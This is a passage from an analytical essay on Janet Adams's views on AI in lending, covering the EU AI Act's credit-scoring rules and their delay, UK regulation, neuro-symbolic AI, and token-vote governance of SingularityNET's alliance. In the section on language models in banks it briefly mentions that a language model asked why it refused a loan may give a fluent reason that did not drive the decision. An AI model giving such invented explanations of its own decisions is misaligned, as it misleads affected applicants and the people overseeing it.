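The plumber from the earlier example might apply to a bank in the EU that built its own loan model. That bank is both the provider, because it developed the system, and the deployer, because it uses it. As provider, it must manage risks throughout the model's life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and logs, test accuracy and security, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The bank can certify its own compliance. The Act does not require an outside auditor for credit scoring, so the forecast of compulsory audits has not come true in this area.

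Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a bank, as deployer, must tell applicants that it uses AI and assign competent people to oversee the system. The Act's 2024 text also requires the bank to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, and gives a refused applicant the right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Banks can meet some duties, such as quality management, by following the governance rules already in EU financial law.

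Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a credit-scoring model out of the high-risk class because, according to the Commission, a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose. The Act exempts minor or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, as credit scoring normally does. Adams and Hagras treated human review as one of the conditions for using a black-box model, whereas the Act requires human oversight whether or not the model is interpretable and leaves the choice of model to the bank.

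Under the Commission's draft examples, the high-risk category includes AI systems used for mortgages and ordinary consumer loans. It excludes those used for premium credit cards and holiday loans, because the Commission does not consider these essential services. It also excludes systems that set prices, unless they assess creditworthiness too.

The high-risk rules also exclude some lending to small businesses. A sole trader counts as a natural person, so a model that uses her personal finances to decide on her loan is high-risk, unless she applies for a business loan and the model uses only business data. A model that scores limited companies is also exempt, even if the bank checks the owner's credit to support the company's loan. Much of the lending in a division like the one where Adams led AI at TSB would therefore fall outside these rules if an EU bank did it.

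AI systems whose main purpose is to detect fraud are explicitly exempt from the high-risk requirements. A bank can therefore use AI to spot forged identity papers or altered payslips without meeting those requirements, even if it then uses the output in a credit assessment. The exemption does not cover systems against money laundering, but these fall outside the high-risk category anyway unless the bank also uses them to judge creditworthiness.

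There are good reasons for the exception, since a detailed explanation could help a fraudster try again. But an honest applicant whose payslip is wrongly flagged as suspicious loses the loan, just like an applicant with a low score. The two refusals are equally harmful in terms of conduct risk, and the wrongly suspected applicant may find it harder to learn what happened.

### The delay to December 2027

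The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator, AKOS. Rules for AI inside regulated products follow in August 2028.

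The legislators' main reason was that the technical standards and the national bodies meant to supervise compliance were late. Koshiyama and colleagues had counted on European standards bodies to produce such standards over the next few years. Without these standards, a bank that wants assurance has no agreed test to pass.

Some older systems will have even longer to comply. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules apply to such systems only once their design changes significantly. A bank might therefore prefer to keep an ageing loan model instead of replacing it with a better one, which would run against the law's purpose.

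The amendment also helps auditors test for bias. To measure whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a bank needs data on applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law normally makes hard to use. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, so a bank that buys its scoring model from a supplier can also run the test.

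### Britain's approach

Britain has no list of high-risk uses, so a holiday loan, a mortgage and a mistaken fraud alert can all fall under the same duties to customers. These duties already apply, while the EU's credit-scoring rules are still a year away. But the duties are less specific than the EU rules about what a bank should test and document.

The UK government's adoption plan of July 2026 confirms the second point. Firms found the guidance scattered and asked how general principles apply in practice, particularly on the Consumer Duty, model risk, explainability and accountability. The plan recommends that regulators confirm their approach and work together on clearer guidance.

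The plan's proposal on assurance is close to what Koshiyama and colleagues had in mind. It suggests that the industry explore a scheme in which qualified assessors check AI suppliers against agreed standards on matters such as transparency, security and reliability. Regulators might accept a certificate as evidence of basic due diligence, so that banks would not each have to send the same supplier the same questionnaire. The scheme would be voluntary, at least at first. Even if a supplier were certified, the bank and its senior manager in charge of lending would remain responsible for how the bank uses the model.

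This division makes sense because an assessor can establish whether a supplier's model is secure and well documented, but not whether it suits one bank's customers. A model that works well for salaried borrowers could pass the supplier's audit and still be inaccurate for the plumber.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also overhauled Britain's rules on automated decisions, as the law firm Skadden (2026) discusses. It gives firms more freedom to make significant decisions without human involvement, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The plumber could use these rights against a refusal even if the bank had complied with every rule on model risk.

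### Adams's own position

Adams does not appear to have commented publicly on the AI Act, the White Paper or the choice between the EU's approach and Britain's. Her biography on Mondo.NYC credits her with "published works on Ethics and Regulation of AI", presumably the two co-authored papers. She told TechRound that she had long worked to make advanced technologies "more transparent, ethical and accessible", a general aim that does not address legislation.

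In both papers, Adams and her co-authors based the amount of scrutiny on what a model does, which is compatible with the AI Act's list of uses and with British practice. The objection to sectoral labels is not evidence that she opposes the Act, because the Act does not rely on such labels. The forecast of compulsory audits does not show that she wants the state to impose them. Her published work differs most clearly from current law in favouring readable models by default, which neither the EU nor Britain has adopted.

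## Her views as an AI executive: explainable systems and shared governance

Adams continued to argue for explainable AI after she left banking. In 2020 she had recommended fuzzy rules to lenders, but by 2023 she was recommending neuro-symbolic AI, which SingularityNET develops. By then she was also arguing that a dispersed community should control the most powerful systems.

She has a commercial interest in both arguments. IFA Berlin's *Archived Speakers* credits her with co-founding Zarqa, a SingularityNET venture that builds language models with a symbolic component. She co-founded the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, a group of AI projects that share a crypto token, and Podchaser's *Breaking Down Artificial General Intelligence and AI Trends with Janet Adams* lists her as one of its directors. Businesses she helps to run would gain if banks lost confidence in ordinary language models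 or governments came to prefer decentralised AI. Most of her statements also come from friendly interviews and conference talks, where few people challenged her.

### Neuro-symbolic AI

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit rules or logical reasoning. The network learns patterns from data, and the symbolic part holds statements that a person can read. Designers can build rules into a network before training it, extract rules from a trained network, or pass the network's output to a separate reasoning program.

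Research on the idea predates SingularityNET. In a presentation on AI in finance, d'Avila Garcez (2020) dates it to the late 1990s. He describes a 2018 investment system in which neural networks learn from market data and if-then rules explain which past episode the system is drawing on, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers.

Adams told Silicon Luxembourg, apparently in 2023, that her company's neuro-symbolic methods were "explainable by design", the standard she and Hagras had proposed for banks. Suppose the plumber from the earlier examples applies to a lender with such a system. A neural network reads her bank statements and estimates her monthly income. Under a written rule, the lender refuses any loan whose repayments exceed 15 per cent of that estimate. She earns £3,000 a month on average, and her repayments would be £380 a month, just under 13 per cent of her income. But the network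 mistakes some of her customers' payments for transfers between her own accounts and estimates her income at £2,000. The repayments come to 19 per cent of that estimate, so the lender refuses the loan.

The lender can tell her exactly why, and she can see the wrong income figure and dispute it, which a neural network on its own would not allow. The rule is explainable by design, but the system as a whole is only partly explainable because nobody can easily say why the network misjudged her income. The network may be making the same mistake about thousands of other self-employed people.

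Adams also said that because these systems are explainable, developers can program them with "the right ethics". This is a weaker argument, since a readable rule can still discriminate. She called the company's algorithms "ethical by design", meaning that their makers intend them to benefit humanity, but a bank could not satisfy the Consumer Duty with good intentions alone.

She says neuro-symbolic systems can also check themselves against a world model, an internal representation of how things work. She discussed world models in a February 2026 interview on the podcast The Future of Money, *Are World Models the Future of AI?* (2026), which still introduced her as SingularityNET's chief operating officer. This check helps only if the world model is right. In the plumber's case, a model that assumed regular monthly pay would confirm the mistake.

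### Language models in banks

In 2019 Adams ranked deep neural networks above all other AI methods. Four years later she told Silicon Luxembourg that language models, which are built from them, had "no way of knowing whether they are right or wrong". She thought this severely limited their use wherever errors matter.

Her objection later became stronger. According to TeamDay's *Why 95% of AI Pilots Fail* (2026), she told the Global AI Show that industries that cannot tolerate mistakes, including finance and healthcare, cannot effectively use language models for any serious processing. The TeamDay page appears to be a machine-generated summary, so her exact words may have differed. She probably gave the talk in Abu Dhabi; FXStreet's *Global AI Show Abu Dhabi 2025 concludes as a defining platform* (2026) reports that the show took place there on 8 and 9 December 2025.

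This goes too far as a general claim, because banks already rely on models that make mistakes. A lender that approves everyone with a default risk below 5 per cent knows that some of them will default. It needs to know how often the model is wrong, what the errors cost and whether anyone will catch them. A language model that summarises complaints for a case handler can do serious work at an error rate that would be unacceptable in a system that refuses loans by itself.

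Her claim is more convincing for the refusals. If a bank asks a language model why it turned the plumber down, the model will give a fluent reason, but, as with SHAP, that reason may not be what led to the decision.

Developments in 2026 also count against the general claim, though not decisively. PwC's *Series 8 Episode 7*, a podcast on financial regulation, describes British firms moving from experimenting with AI to using it at scale, and from systems that support decisions to systems that take actions. PwC advises companies on such projects, and "AI" covers more than language models, so the podcast does not show how much serious work banks give to language models.

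Adams seems to think that language models need a reasoning component before a bank can trust them with important decisions. She does not seem to want businesses to abandon these models. Zarqa builds hybrid ones, and she told TechRound that the alliance was releasing an open language model called ASI-1.

### The figure from MIT

In the same talk, Adams cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reporting that 95 per cent of generative AI pilots show no measurable return. The figure comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which applies it inconsistently, stating in one place that 95 per cent of organisations get no return and in another that only 5 per cent of pilots produce substantial value.

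Of the organisations studied, 60 per cent had evaluated a custom or vendor-built system, 20 per cent had reached a pilot and 5 per cent had put one into production. By this measure, three quarters of the organisations with pilots failed to reach production, not 95 per cent. For general-purpose chatbots, about 83 per cent of pilots led to implementation. Those chatbots are language models too, so the poor results of custom tools can't simply be due to the underlying technology.

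The method was also fairly loose. The researchers counted a custom tool as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. They relied on interviews instead of company accounts, and called their figures "directionally accurate". PPC Land reports that they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public projects. Estrada (2025), writing in Fortune, puts the number of interviews at 150. She also describes the successful 5 per cent as pilots that rapidly increased revenue, which a bank's complaints tool might never do even if it worked well.

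Adams and the MIT researchers also explain the failures differently. According to TeamDay, she blames hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods, and considers it fundamental to how neural networks work. The researchers mainly blame tools that don't learn from feedback or fit into existing work. They call it a myth that model quality, law, data and risk hold AI back most, although concerns about model quality came second in their own survey of barriers.

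Their findings on high-stakes work are closer to her view. Users preferred people to AI by nine to one for complex, long-term tasks. But the researchers put this down to AI's lack of memory and adaptability, and they recommend agents that retain what they learn. They also mention early experiments with agents that monitor and approve routine financial transactions, which is arguably the kind of processing Adams ruled out. The 95 per cent figure therefore gives little support to her case against language models and is not evidence that neuro-symbolic systems would do better.

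### The argument for decentralised control

Adams bases her argument about governance on the power that AGI would give its owners. According to TeamDay, she called AGI development a winner-takes-all race and warned against ownership by a few large technology companies or governments. She had told Silicon Luxembourg that AI would create enormous wealth and that big technology firms should not dictate all the rules. She wants a large community to build and govern open-source systems, with voting rights for its members.

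Adams thinks blockchain is the best technology for making AI democratic. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, so that no single party can easily alter it. In BeInCrypto's *Blockchain Essential for Democratizing AI, Says SingularityNET COO*, apparently from 2023, she accepted that democratic AI was possible without blockchain, but said it would take much more engineering, time and money.

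The same article quotes two sceptics from the crypto industry. Andre Cronje, who founded the blockchain platform Fantom, said, "Blockchains don't improve AI", and Lex Sokolin of Consensys called the two technologies "orthogonal vectors". Neither claim refutes Adams, even if true, because she was talking about who controls AI. A public record of votes could help with that even if it made no model more accurate. But a blockchain normally records accounts rather than people, so it does not show whether one person cast many votes through different accounts.

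Adams also expects decentralised development to be faster. She told Waters in late 2025 that AI was becoming roughly ten times more capable every year, and that no single company could keep up by hiring teams and setting budgets in the usual way. She did not say how she measured capability. Her hope of winning the race is hard to combine with community control, because consulting a large community takes time.

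When Waters asked how she kept the technology ethical, Adams said her conduct work at HSBC had taught her to use advanced tools for good. She also said SingularityNET had safeguards at every stage, from data governance to development. She wanted to gather ethical views from diverse groups so that an AGI's decisions would reflect the widest range of human input. In 2023 she had described one way to do this, a "human training layer" through which millions of people could help train a model.

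This reproduces only part of what a conduct department does. By gathering views, developers can learn what people value and may discover harms they hadn't thought of. But conduct staff also check what happened to customers, and the regulator can penalise a bank that treats them badly. Someone harmed by an AI system needs somebody to put the harm right, even if the developers consulted millions of people beforehand.

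Adams's interest in who takes part in AI governance goes back to her time in banking. According to her Mondo.NYC biography, she founded an informal group of senior women in 2019 to assess and reduce the damage AI could do to women's jobs, particularly in developing markets. The group does not appear to have published any findings. Her IFA Berlin biography also mentions an interest in AI speech translation for languages with little training data. She told TechRound that she would judge her own success partly by whether she empowered "underrepresented voices". Women in developing countries who may lose their jobs to AI have a strong interest in how companies use it, but they probably own no crypto tokens and so could be excluded from governance by token holders.

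### Who decides in a token vote

SingularityNET's most important recent vote was on merging its token, AGIX, with those of Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol in 2024. The Artificial Superintelligence Alliance told AGIX holders in *How do I vote on the proposal?* that the rule would be "one token one vote". This made the vote more like a shareholders' meeting than a democratic election, since a holder with a million tokens had as many votes as 10,000 people with 100 each.

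Reports of token votes can confuse tokens with people. Blockcast's *SingularityNET initiates Phase 2 of migration to Cardano* reports that more than 90 per cent voted in favour in an earlier vote, and counts these supporters as 187,794,269 "members". The number almost certainly refers to tokens, since it is larger than the turnout in any American presidential election.

CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports that a "significant majority" of AGIX holders approved the merger. SingularityNET does not appear to have published the turnout or the share of votes its largest holders cast. Fetch.ai held a separate vote on absorbing AGIX, for which Valopers' *ASI-02* (2024) records about 240.8 million tokens in favour and 1.1 million against, or 99.55 per cent support. Turnout was 43.79 per cent, just above the required 40 per cent. The proposal would have failed if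 the holders of about 21 million of those tokens had not voted.

Ocean's token holders may not have voted. Fetch.ai's announcement, *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), mentions votes only by the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities.

Such large majorities do not prove that a few insiders decided the result. DefiLlama's *SingularityDAO* lists 11 proposals at that sister project. All of them passed, but two in 2024 had only about 70 per cent support. Organisers may also discuss proposals in advance and drop the unpopular ones. Defenders of token voting can also argue that holders have a financial reason to pay attention and that outsiders can check the count.

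But a few holders can outweigh everyone else. More than 15,100 addresses took part when the crypto project Stargate voted to accept a takeover, and two of them supplied over half of the support, according to The Defiant's *Stargate Approves $110 Million Takeover by LayerZero*. The one-token-one-vote rule would allow AGIX votes to be equally concentrated, though the Stargate vote does not show that they were.

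One alternative is quadratic voting, in which a holder's votes equal the square root of her tokens. A holder with 100 tokens gets 10 votes, and one with a million gets 1,000. But the larger holder could split her tokens among 10,000 accounts of 100 each and get 100,000 votes. To prevent this, the organisers would have to verify that each account belongs to a different person. They would also have to do this under one person, one vote, which would fit Adams's appeals to democracy better than the rule the alliance used.

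### When a decentralised system wrongly refuses a loan

Suppose the plumber applies to a lender that no bank runs, and the system refuses the loan by mistake. An independent developer supplied the credit model through an open marketplace. Token holders voted on the cutoff for refusals, and a smart contract, a program that carries out its terms automatically on a blockchain, pays out the loans. Adams told Waters she expects something similar, with AI agents and smart contracts autonomously carrying out complex financial processes on ASI Chain, a blockchain the alliance is building.

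If the code is public, an expert might work out what happened. The plumber probably could not, and nobody has to do it for her unless the project has given somebody the job. The developer may blame the data, and the data supplier may blame the cutoff.

Token holders could vote to suspend the model, but that could take days. Fetch.ai's merger vote lasted five, and a system that handles 200 applications a day would decide another 1,000 in that time. The project could give a few people emergency powers to stop the model sooner, but they would then hold much of the control that decentralisation was meant to spread. Token holders could also vote to compensate the plumber, but the money would come from a fund that supports the value of their own tokens.

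A British bank might treat the plumber badly, but she could complain to it and then take the case to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. The bank's staff can switch off a faulty model without waiting for a public vote, and a named senior manager may have to answer to regulators. Since consumer lending in Britain generally requires FCA authorisation, a lawful decentralised lender would probably need an authorised company behind it too. That company would have duties to the plumber whatever the token holders had decided.

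The law on responsibility is less settled for decentralised projects themselves. Daodu (2026), in *SEC Staff Says Token Holders Who Vote Don't Automatically Control a Network*, reports the view of staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Their view suggests that the plumber could not simply assume that the voters were in charge, although the staff were not ruling on compensation for customers. The view also protects small holders from answering for a network they barely influence.

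A dispute within Adams's own alliance shows how hard it can be to establish who was in control. She told TechRound that the alliance's formation had shown that decentralisation and cooperation are compatible. Ocean left in October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that each foundation had kept its own governance and that Fetch.ai described the alliance as "voluntary cooperation", which implies that Ocean was free to leave by design.

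Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean and its founders in New York the following month. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, they allege that Ocean had set aside about 700 million tokens for a self-governing community. They say it then moved community assets to a Cayman Islands company, converted about 661 million of the tokens into 286 million Fetch.ai tokens, and sold roughly 263 million of those. They also claim that a small group controlled an organisation that was supposed to run itself. Ocean contests the claims, and its lawyer called the suit "very strange". SingularityNET is not a plaintiff, and its chief executive, Ben Goertzel, said he would leave the legal side to the lawyers.

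In February 2026 the founders argued that the court had no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over the decentralised organisation, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. They may be right, though the argument does not settle whether they did anything wrong. But the plumber could hardly afford to litigate which country's courts should hear a complaint about a £12,000 loan.

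Adams could reply that a named manager solves a different problem, since the Senior Managers Regime gives the public no say in what a powerful company builds. Her main fear is an AGI owner too powerful for anyone to restrain, and open code and dispersed control might make that less likely. A project could also combine dispersed control with a manager who answers for mistakes. She told TechRound that the future of intelligence must be "accessible, accountable and shared", but she does not appear to have said publicly who should answer to someone like the plumber.
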